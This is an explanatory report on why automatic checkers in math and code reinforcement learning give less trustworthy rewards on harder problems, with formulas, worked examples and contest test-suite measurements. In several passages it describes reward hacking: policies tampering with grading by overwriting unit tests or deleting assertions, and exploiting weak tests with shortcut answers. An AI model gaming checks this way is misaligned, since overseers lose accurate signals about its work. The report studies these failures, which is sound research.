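# The reliability of automatic checkers on harder problems in math and code reinforcement learning

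## How math and code answers are checked during training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program accepts or rejects the attempt, and training then makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Papers usually call this program a verifier; this report calls it a checker. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RLVR the new major stage of training in 2025. Developers now train models on problems that few people could grade by hand, so they rely on checkers to stay accurate as the problems get harder.

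The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models. In the earlier standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network (a reward model) is trained on their preferences to score responses. *Tulu 3* kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a simple function that gives 10 points for a correct response and 0 for any other. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Over 10,400 training steps, one of the company's models improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition.

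### One training step

Suppose the problem asks for the probability of at least two heads in three tosses of a fair coin. The answer is 1/2. The policy, as researchers call the model in training, writes a group of separate responses; DeepSeek sampled 16 for each question. Each response reasons its way to a final answer and puts that answer in a box. The checker compares the box with the stored answer and pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (DeepSeek also paid a reward for correct formatting, which matters little here.)

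Then comes the update. DeepSeek used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward in its group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the response's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the text in that response, and a negative one lowers it. Two further terms limit how much a single update can change the policy and how far the policy can drift from a reference copy of itself.

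For example, if 4 of 16 responses earn the reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If only 1 of 16 earns it, that response gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. Because a rare success gets such a large advantage, it matters a great deal that the response is actually correct. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, as happens when a problem is far too easy or far too hard for the policy.

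Whether a response is correct affects this calculation only through $r_i$, the checker's verdict. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong responses.

### Matching answers, running tests, checking proofs

For most math problems, the checker extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form, and compares it with a stored reference answer. Gupta and Joshi give a simple example of how this can fail: "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares them as text may treat them as different. A response to the coin problem that ends in "0.5" would then earn no reward. Developers can instead use symbolic algebra or compare answers numerically within a tolerance, but a tolerance of 0.001 would accept "0.333" when the exact answer is 1/3. Neither method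 helps if the reference answer is wrong.

Many different programs can solve the same task, so the checker runs each program on a test suite, which is a set of inputs with expected outputs or assertions that must hold. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the suite has two tests, one where the list 1, 2, 3 must give 2 and one where the list 5, 9 must give 5. A program that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last entry passes both, but on the list 4, 4, 1 it returns 4 instead of 1. The wrong program passes because neither test repeats the largest number. A suite can also reject correct programs if it tests for something the task left open, such as the order in which a program lists its results.

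In formal mathematics, the policy writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and the kernel, a small core of the software, accepts or rejects the proof by fixed logical rules. This is about as close to an exact checker as anyone has. But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, which a person or a model had to translate from the original problem. For example, a problem about whole numbers from 1 to 10 might be mistranslated with the condition "$n \ge 10$ and $n \le 1$". No number satisfies both, so any claim about such an $n$ is true, and the kernel will accept a very short proof of it. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, a property called statement fidelity. Gupta and Joshi also stress this limit.

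Many tasks, such as writing a proof in ordinary English, have no boxed number to match and no code to run. The usual substitute is a model grader, a language model that reads the response, often alongside a reference solution or grading criteria, and returns a verdict. Model graders handle differences in notation well, where string comparison fails, but they are also neural networks that a policy can learn to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested this on math problems by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the more trusted judge. With a model trained specifically for grading, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment. Training with a rule-based checker showed no such instability.

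### The reputation of checkable rewards

Results like that one help explain why so many researchers came to regard programs as safe from reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* calls its rule-based checks reliable and predicts strong results on any task that a checker can evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans".

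Others made stronger claims. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) called exact matching unhackable. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) argued that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The survey also concedes that a reward for final answers treats a lucky guess the same as a rigorous proof, which is in tension with that claim. In December 2025, Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* credited the method's success to "objective (non-gameable) reward functions". The view still appeared in November 2026, when *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* opened with the premise that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact" and looked for problems elsewhere.

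Some papers state the claim more carefully. *VeriGate* (2026) describes rewards for final answers as difficult to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy", which is close to true by definition and depends entirely on whether the verifier can be trusted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, favors programs partly because they are consistent. A program returns the same score every time, using almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can find. That consistency is useful, but the two-test suite above is also consistent, and it will reward the same wrong program every time.

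### Counting a checker's mistakes

To measure a checker's reliability, we need a second, more accurate way to grade responses, such as an expert or a much larger test suite. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, and an expert and the checker each grade all of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 180 | 40 | 220 |
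| Checker rejects | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 40 wrong responses that the checker accepts are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, 40 out of 800, or 5%. The 20 correct responses that it rejects are false negatives. The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, 20 out of 200, or 10%. Recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, is one minus the false negative rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 180 out of 220, or about 82%. The true pass rate, the share of all responses that are correct, is 20%, but the pass rate measured by the checker is 22%.

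The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. In the same table, the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, and 18% of the rewards go to wrong answers (a precision of 82%), which sounds far more alarming. The false positive rate is calculated only from wrong responses, while precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds, so precision can change even when the checker has not.

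In mathematics, a "correct" response can mean one with the right final answer, or one whose reasoning is also valid. A response that reaches the right answer of 1/2 through two errors that cancel is correct by the first standard but a false positive by the second. Cui and colleagues warn that rewarding only outcomes may encourage such solutions, and that complicated tasks could amplify the problem. Gupta and Joshi usually judge correctness by the final answer and note that this is already a choice. A study that grades the reasoning will report many more false positives than one that grades only answers, even with an identical checker, so error rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

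### Two meanings of "hard"

Studies also define "harder problems" in different ways. Some use human ratings, such as a contest site's difficulty score for a programming problem or an expert's estimate of how long a software fix would take. Others measure how rarely a particular model solves the problem. These measures can disagree, since a tedious calculation can be hard for people but trivial for a model, and a puzzle that depends on reading a diagram can be the reverse. Difficulty for a model also changes during training. For example, the policy might solve a problem once in 16 attempts one week and half the time the next.

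The second sense of difficulty is more directly relevant to training, because the advantage formula depends on how many responses in the group succeed, not on human effort. However, researchers normally use the checker to measure how often a model solves a problem. If a test suite wrongly rejects every correct program, the measured success rate is zero and the problem looks extremely hard. Sorting problems by measured success rate therefore puts these broken problems in the hardest group, whatever the true relation between difficulty and checker error. A weak suite that accepts incorrect programs makes its problem look easy. Human ratings mostly avoid this circularity, but they are less informative about what a given policy can do.

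### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that checkers get worse on harder problems can mean that their error rates rise. For example, a test suite that accepts 5% of wrong programs on easy problems might accept 15% on hard ones, perhaps because hard problems have more edge cases for the suite to miss. An answer checker might also reject more correct responses because the answers to hard problems can be written in many ways. Both explanations are plausible but need to be tested by comparing the checker's verdicts with those of a more reliable judge on responses at several levels of difficulty. The results could easily differ between test suites, answer matching and formal proofs.

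Lower reliability can also mean that rewards carry less information even though the checker's false positive and false negative rates stay the same. When the policy is right less often, more of the responses being checked are wrong, so false positives make up a larger share of the rewards. This follows from arithmetic, but finding the size of the effect for an actual checker takes an experiment, because it depends on the false positive rate.

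Finally, it can mean that the policy exploits errors more. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn to exploit errors tied to a property of the response, such as a keyword or a bug that no test case covers, if it produces that property often enough for training to reinforce it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes two forms of exploitation. A policy may tamper with the grading itself, such as by overwriting unit tests or deleting assertions, or it may satisfy a checker that tests only part of what makes an answer correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an example of the second form, in which models were asked to infer a general rule from labeled examples but often listed each example's label instead.

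Evidence about exploitation has to come from observing models, ideally during training, and researchers disagree about whether training makes it worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts in the literature: one holds that RLVR tolerates false positives and that any hacking was already present in the model before training, and the other that training actively amplifies hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a theoretical condition under which wrong responses become a growing share of the accepted ones, so precision falls as training continues. Published error rates do little to decide between these accounts because almost all of them, as Gupta and Joshi observe, come from fixed sets of responses, while a policy's responses keep changing during training.

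The three claims can be true or false independently. For example, a checker's rewards could become less trustworthy on harder problems even if its false positive rate fell, as long as the policy's success rate fell faster than the false positive rate.

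## Theory: why a fixed checker gives weaker rewards on harder problems

Take a checker with the same error rates on every problem: it accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. Its rewards still become less trustworthy on harder problems, simply because the policy gets more of them wrong. ("Harder" in this section means a lower true pass rate for the policy in training.)

Let $p$ be the true pass rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. The checker rightly accepts a share $pR$ of all responses and wrongly accepts a share $(1-p)F$, so

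$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

For 10,000 responses at each of three pass rates, that gives:

| True pass rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is correct by $R/F$, which is 18 here. At a pass rate of 50%, the odds start even and rise to 18 to 1. At 0.5%, they start at 1 to 199 and rise only to 18 to 199, so most accepted responses are still wrong. To get back to 95% precision at that pass rate, the checker could accept only about one in 4,200 wrong responses, instead of one in 20.

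The checker's pass rate is also misleading on very hard problems. On problems the policy solves 0.5% of the time, the checker accepts 543 of 10,000 responses, a pass rate of 5.4%, which is more than ten times the true rate. A problem the policy can never solve would have a pass rate of 5%, so the two kinds of problem are hard to tell apart from the checker's results alone.

Real training data show a similar pattern when a response counts as correct only if its reasoning is also sound. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) grouped problems partly by how often the model solved them before training, sampled 100 from each group, and examined only responses with the right final answer. The reasoning in those responses was worse on problems the model rarely solved. This fits the formula, but it doesn't show that the false positive rate was constant. Flawed reasoning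 may also reach the right answer more often on hard problems, which would lower precision further.

### Why low precision need not reverse learning

Even if 92% of the rewards go to wrong responses, training won't necessarily make the policy worse. Wrong responses get most of the rewards because there are so many of them, but each one is still much less likely to be rewarded than a correct response.

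What matters for the average direction of the update is the difference between the two acceptance rates, $J = R - F$, which statisticians call Youden's index. Here it is 0.85. The mean reward is $pR + (1-p)F$, or equivalently $F + pJ$. If training subtracts this mean from every reward, the expected advantages are

$$\text{correct: } R - (F + pJ) = (1-p)J \qquad \text{wrong: } F - (F + pJ) = -pJ$$

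Whenever $J$ is positive, training shifts probability from wrong responses to correct ones on average, whatever the checker's precision. Gupta and Joshi note that these expressions are exact only for mean-centred rewards, and that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor.

On hard problems, though, a correct response gets a large advantage while a wrong one gets almost no penalty. At a pass rate of 50%, a correct response has an expected advantage of +0.425 and a wrong one −0.425. At a pass rate of 0.5%, the figures are +0.846 and −0.004.

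That −0.004 is also an average over two outcomes. A wrong response that passes gets an advantage of +0.946, the same as a correct response that passes, while a wrong response that fails gets −0.054. These effects roughly cancel over many updates if wrong responses pass at random, but not if some kinds pass more often than others. For a kind that passes at rate $F_k$, the expected advantage is $F_k - F - pJ$, which approaches $F_k - F$ as $p$ approaches zero. Any kind of wrong response that passes more often than the average wrong response then gains probability.

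Suppose one shortcut makes up 5% of the wrong responses and always passes, while all other wrong responses fail. The checker's overall error rates are the same as before, and $J$ is still 0.85. At a pass rate of 0.5%, the shortcut has an expected advantage of +0.946. Correct responses have an expected advantage of only +0.846, because the checker rejects a tenth of them. The shortcut is also ten times as common as a correct response. As training makes the shortcut more common, the false positive rate rises and $J$ falls, so a $J$ that is positive at the start of training may not stay positive.

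### A group with no correct response

With an exact checker, a group of 16 responses that are all wrong has no effect on the update. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses this fact to predict whether a model will learn a rare skill during training. It estimates how often the base model would succeed with that skill at least once in a group.

With a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one of the 16 passes is

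$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

When all 16 responses in a group are wrong, the chance that exactly one passes the checker is 37%. GRPO then gives that response an advantage of about 3.9, the same as it would give a single correct response among 16. This is nearly four times the advantage of a correct response on a medium problem, where half the responses pass. The wrong response's group also has no correct response to offset it. Most of the increase comes from dividing by the standard deviation, since mean-centring alone would give an advantage of 0.94.

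Even when the policy has a small chance of success, most accepted responses are still wrong. At a true pass rate of 0.5%, a group contains on average about 0.8 false passes and 0.07 accepted correct responses.

Graded rewards can also give a failed response a positive advantage, even when the checker accepts no wrong answers. *CoRPO* (2025) describes training in which a failed response can get partial credit, for example from a model grader. If 15 responses score −1 and another failure scores −0.6, the mean is −0.975, so the response that scored −0.6 gets a positive advantage. *CoRPO* notes that this is common early in training and on difficult tasks, where most attempts fail.

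### When a checker's errors cluster

The 56% figure assumes that each wrong response independently has a 5% chance of passing the checker. That assumption is doubtful because all 16 responses come from the same policy and answer the same question.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly the errors of rule-based answer checkers correlate within a group. The data were 24,998 groups of eight responses to math problems, all from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation was 0.53, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the checker errs on all of a group's responses or none. By a standard survey-sampling formula, eight responses with that correlation carry about as much information about checker error as 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered strongly for answers with fractions, square roots or intervals, and hardly at all for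 answers that differed only in units or percent signs.

The cause of the correlation is less clear than its size. If some problems have a higher error rate, pooling them with the rest produces a positive correlation even when errors are independent within each problem. Xin notes this and doesn't try to separate the effect of problem difficulty from that of a shared answer form. In either case, errors cluster within training groups.

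In the 16-response example, suppose that each problem has its own false positive rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1) with a mean of 5% and Xin's correlation of 0.53. Applying Xin's figure to false positives is only an illustration, because answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The chance of at least one false pass in an all-wrong group would fall from 56% to about 15%, and the chance of exactly one would fall from 37% to about 4%. Groups with any false passes would have more than five on average. With a correlation of 1, the checker would accept all 16 responses or none, so every advantage would be zero.

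Clustering therefore confines checker errors to a few hard problems and leaves the rest with correct rewards. This is not necessarily better, because the policy returns to those few problems during training. A weak test suite rewards the same wrong responses on every visit, whereas the effects of independent errors tend to average out because they reward a different wrong response each time.

Clustering seems to reduce the harm from errors that experimenters inject at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of a clean run's when the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups were corrupted. Corrupting the rewards of only 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

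### Slower learning, or a different destination

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a faulty checker merely slows training or changes where it ends up. Their analysis sorts a policy's possible responses to a problem into recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong. It then tracks the average effect of GRPO updates while ignoring the luck of individual samples, a simplification that physicists call a mean-field model. Written for the true pass rate, the central equation is

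$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. With a positive $J$ the pass rate climbs toward 100%, with a negative $J$ it sinks toward zero, and with $J = 0$ it drifts. Hence the slogan of the paper, "rate, not fate": as long as $J$ is positive, errors change only the speed. There is one exception. A policy that never produces a correct response stays at zero, since training has nothing to amplify.

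The slowdown on hard problems is worse than the slogan suggests. Rad and colleagues estimate that checker errors multiply the number of training steps by roughly $1/J$, so $J = 0.5$ would double it. For the 90%/5% checker, $1/J$ is only 1.18. But the slowdown also depends on the pass rate through $\sigma$, because on hard problems false positives add variance to rewards that would otherwise almost all be zero. By the equation, training with this checker runs at 85% of the speed of training with a perfect one when the pass rate is 50%, at 64% when it is 5%, and at only 26% when it is 0.5%. Even with a perfect checker, training would be some 350 times slower at 0.5% than at 50%, so the checker's errors remove most of a signal that is already very small.

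To test the prediction about the sign of $J$, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped some at random to set the error rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
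|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly complete for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that part of it came from overlong responses, which the training software cut off and scored as zero.

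In the two rows with $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to its formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas favor the checker with no false negatives, which did worse. The $\sigma$ term explains the difference better, because at the base model's average pass rate, learning under the equation is more than twice as fast with the 70% false negative rate as with the 70% false positive rate.

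These experiments support the claim about direction much better than the claim about where training ends up. No run with a faulty checker caught up with the clean run in 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end. They also switched off the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference copy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty on, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, though the policy still ends up better than the reference copy if $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues also find, in their analysis of the penalty, that where training settles depends on $J$.

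Even the weak test suites used in practice usually have a positive $J$. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with such suites and found that, as the theory predicts, false positives did not take up a growing share of the rewards. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs. This reward was concentrated on particular tasks, which an audit could identify in advance but an average $J$ for the whole training set would not reveal.

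### The same error, every time

The bigger problem with "rate, not fate" is that it assumes a checker's errors are random. In Rad and colleagues' model and experiments, the checker errs independently on each check, so a wrong response that passes once will probably fail the next time. But a test suite that passes a wrong program will pass it every time.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a checker that always gives the same response the same verdict. It proves that, as the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks to zero, the best policy for a single problem becomes the reference policy restricted to accepted responses, which keep their original proportions. The final accuracy is therefore the checker's precision on that problem, meaning the share of accepted responses that are correct.

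For the 90%/5% checker on a problem with a 0.5% pass rate, this gives a final accuracy of 8%. Rad and colleagues' equation, with the same recall, false positive rate and $J$, gives 100%. The entire difference comes from whether the checker's errors are fixed for each response or random. The fixed-verdict assumption is much more realistic for test suites and answer matching, but Dorner and colleagues' result treats each problem in isolation. A real policy learns from many problems at once, and a bug that passes on one may fail on others often enough for training to discourage it.

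### Why more attempts don't help

The restricted policy in that proof is equivalent to sampling responses until the checker accepts one. Developers do this at inference time to get better answers from a finished model, and they also do it to collect training data. For a while it seemed that weak models could match strong ones this way, given enough computing power.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of varying ability write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to judge whether the programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set. For several of the weaker models, unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt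 by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computation, and was sometimes zero. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that first passes on a late attempt is more likely to be a false positive.

An exact formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, makes the ceiling visible. If the procedure draws $N$ responses and picks at random among those the checker accepts, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

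$$S_N = \frac{pR}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pR + (1-p)F$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts anything, and the fraction in front of it is the precision. More attempts can only raise the bracket to 1. At a true pass rate of 0.5%, our checker gives a 4.9% chance of success with 16 attempts and 8.3% with 100, and it stays at 8.3% from then on. After 1,000 attempts there is a 99% chance that the policy has written at least one correct response, but the procedure has no way to pick it out. (The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent.)

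Iyengar also found that the false positive rate is higher for more capable models on three programming benchmarks. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result. The two results seem to point in opposite directions, but they are about different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues' curves show precision, the share of accepted programs that are right. A strong model can write wrong programs that are harder to catch and still have better precision, because it writes so few wrong programs. Iyengar's finding also means that the fixed false positive rate assumed so far is only an approximation, even on a fixed set of tests.

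Checking each response several times would work well if errors were independent, but in Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 competition math problems were accepted by at least six of eight model graders. Given enough attempts, a majority vote lowers precision whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that real graders met this condition on the math problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

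When the checker gives a score instead of a yes or no, another option is to raise the score required for acceptance. Accuracy then depends on how the checker behaves at its strictest setting, where it accepts almost nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove that performance with a few attempts is almost no help in predicting accuracy at this limit. In one of their tests on a grade-school math question, several model graders gave nearly identical results when choosing the best of up to three responses, but their results diverged as the number of responses grew. Even a careful comparison of checkers where success is common can therefore miss the differences that matter on hard problems.

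### How broken tasks pile up among the unsolved

So far we have assumed that every problem has a correct answer that the checker would probably accept. Some problems have no such answer because their reference answers or tests are faulty. Even if these broken problems are rare and unrelated to difficulty, they make up a growing share of the unsolved problems as models improve.

Suppose a fraction $f$ of tasks is broken and nobody can pass them, and a model solves a share $s$ of the sound ones. The unsolved tasks then consist of all the broken ones, $f$, plus the sound ones that the model fails, $(1-f)(1-s)$. The broken share of the unsolved tasks is

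$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-s)}$$

If 5% of tasks are broken and a model solves half of the sound ones, about 10% of the unsolved tasks are broken. That share rises to 21% when the model solves 80% of the sound tasks, 51% at 95%, and 84% at 99%, even though the tasks themselves haven't changed. The share rises faster if errors are more common in tasks that are hard to begin with, and more slowly if some broken tasks can be passed by a trick.

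On a broken task, the checker rejects every correct response, so recall is zero and $J$ is $-F$. If any wrong response can pass, $J$ is negative and training can reinforce only wrong responses, which is worse than wasting computation. A developer who concentrates training on tasks that a strong model still fails is selecting for broken tasks. The formula can't determine how large $f$ is for real tasks, so experts have to examine the failures one by one.

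## Measurements against a trusted judge: tests for programming contests

Even a fixed false positive rate makes rewards less trustworthy on hard problems, but the real rate may vary with difficulty. Programming contests are the best place to check this because they come with a more accurate judge. Sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder run each submitted program on hidden official tests, prepared by the problem setters, and publish a verdict. People who build training datasets reuse the problems but usually have to supply their own tests. When a dataset's tests and the official tests give different verdicts on a program, the dataset's tests are probably wrong.

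### Why hard contest problems are hard to test

Contest problems come with a time limit, so a program can fail by being too slow even if its answers are right, and this kind of failure is harder for tests to catch than a wrong answer. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree with a length on each edge, where the task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. A simple program walks from each node to the root, adding up the edge lengths. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, each walk is about a dozen steps, so the program takes about a million steps in total and finishes almost at once. If the tree is a chain, where each node has a single child, the average walk is 50,000 steps, so the program takes five billion steps and runs out of time. A test suite could hold hundreds of random trees of the maximum size and still accept this program.

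This probably matters more as problems get harder, because a contest problem is often hard precisely because the obvious program is too slow.

The official tests would catch the slow program, but dataset builders mostly can't get them. *VeriContest* (2026) notes that neither LeetCode nor Codeforces releases its hidden tests. Codeforces does show short ones on its results pages, but cuts off anything longer than about 400 characters. A chain of 100,000 nodes takes roughly a million characters to write, so the public data lack the large tests that expose slow programs.

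Judging the output can also be difficult. In He and colleagues' dataset, 25.4% of the problems need a custom output judge, usually because several outputs are correct. For example, one AtCoder problem requires the quotient of two integers to within 0.001. An older dataset's tests rejected a correct program that printed ten decimal places because they compared its output with the stored answer as text.

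DeepMind made an early estimate of how many accepted programs are wrong for CodeContests, a dataset it released in 2022. It took 50 problems that a small model had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each. With about 12 tests per problem, copied from contest sites, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. DeepMind then added tests by mutating existing inputs, for example by changing numbers or swapping characters, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. That cut the figure to 4%. DeepMind called these figures false positive rates, but both are shares of the accepted programs, so they correspond to precisions of 38% and 96%. The share of accepted programs that were either wrong or slow fell only from 88% to 46%. The model had up to a million attempts at each problem, so it probably succeeded very rarely on many of them, and a low pass rate reduces the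 precision of any checker.

### Precision at four levels of difficulty

He and colleagues made the most detailed comparison by difficulty. They collected 1,253 problems, 653 from AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces, and had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and GPT-4o write ten programs for each. They ran the AtCoder programs on official tests, which the site used to publish, and submitted the Codeforces programs to Codeforces. They also drew ten human submissions, which already had official verdicts, for each of 800 Codeforces problems.

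Difficulty is a human rating from Luogu, a Chinese contest site. Its scale has seven levels, from beginner problems to national olympiad problems, and the study combines levels 4 and above. The table below compares the precision of two sets of tests, taking the official verdicts as correct. One set is from TACO, an older dataset whose test inputs come directly from a language model, and the other is HardTests, which He and colleagues built.

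| Programs from | Tests | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | TACO | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 7B | HardTests | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen 14B | TACO | 92.8% | 86.8% | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 14B | HardTests | 93.1% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 99.8% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99.2% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 82.4% |
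| Humans | TACO | 96.3% | 91.5% | 75.9% | 62.2% |
| Humans | HardTests | 93.3% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 64.2% |

Precision falls with difficulty in every row. TACO's tests and HardTests are about equally good on easy problems. On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the 7B model's programs that pass TACO's tests are wrong. With HardTests, the share is a little under half, which is a large improvement but still a poor reward signal. The CodeContests tests are even less precise than TACO's for this model, at 10.8% on the hardest problems.

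Recall does not fall steadily as problems get harder. HardTests accepts 98% of the 7B model's correct programs at difficulty 1, 75% at difficulty 3 and 95% at difficulty 4 and above.

### How much of the decline is due to the tests?

On the hardest problems, the same TACO tests have a precision of 17.8%, 34.1% and 63.3% for the three models, from weakest to strongest. The tests are identical, so the difference must come from the programs. A stronger model solves more problems, so it submits fewer wrong programs for each correct one. Its wrong programs may also fail in different ways.

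To separate the checker from the model, it helps to count how many wrong programs a suite accepts for every correct program that the model writes. With recall $R$, false positive rate $F$ and true pass rate $p$, that number is

$$R\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right) = F \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The published figures are enough to calculate the left side. For the 7B model on the hardest problems, it is about 4.1 false passes per correct program with TACO's tests and 0.75 with HardTests.

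He and colleagues don't report pass rates by difficulty, so readers can't calculate the false positive rate. If the 7B model solved 2% of the hardest problems, TACO's tests would have to accept about 8% of wrong programs to produce 4.1 false passes per correct program. If it solved 10%, they would have to accept about 46%.

A falling pass rate could explain the whole decline for one suite, TACO. Its false passes per correct program grow 140-fold for the 7B model between difficulty 1 and difficulty 4+. If the false positive rate stayed constant, a drop in the model's pass rate from 60% to about 1% would produce the same growth, and such a drop is quite believable for a small model.

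It can't explain both suites at once, though. Both suites tested the same programs, so dividing one suite's false passes by the other's cancels the pass rate and leaves the ratio of their false positive rates. The next table gives TACO's false positive rate as a multiple of HardTests'.

| Programs from | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
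| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Humans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

All four rows end higher than they start, so TACO's false positive rate rises relative to HardTests' as problems get harder. The ratio could increase because TACO's rate rises or because HardTests' rate falls. The first explanation is more natural, because small inputs written by a language model are unlikely to catch slow programs, and slow programs matter more on hard problems.

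The exact numbers should be treated with caution for two reasons. On Codeforces, He and colleagues submitted half of the programs on which the test suites disagreed but only 5% of those on which they agreed, and they don't mention reweighting the results. Without reweighting, this sampling would exaggerate the differences between suites. The AtCoder results don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern. For the 7B model, as difficulty rises, TACO's precision falls from 99.5% to 26.0% and HardTests' from 98.2% to 58.3%, while the ratio of TACO's false positive rate to HardTests' rises from 0.2 to 3.7. Some of the samples are also small. In the combined results for the 7B model at difficulty 4+, every suite's recall is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the model wrote only about 20 correct programs. The low ratios at difficulty 1 are also based on very few false passes.

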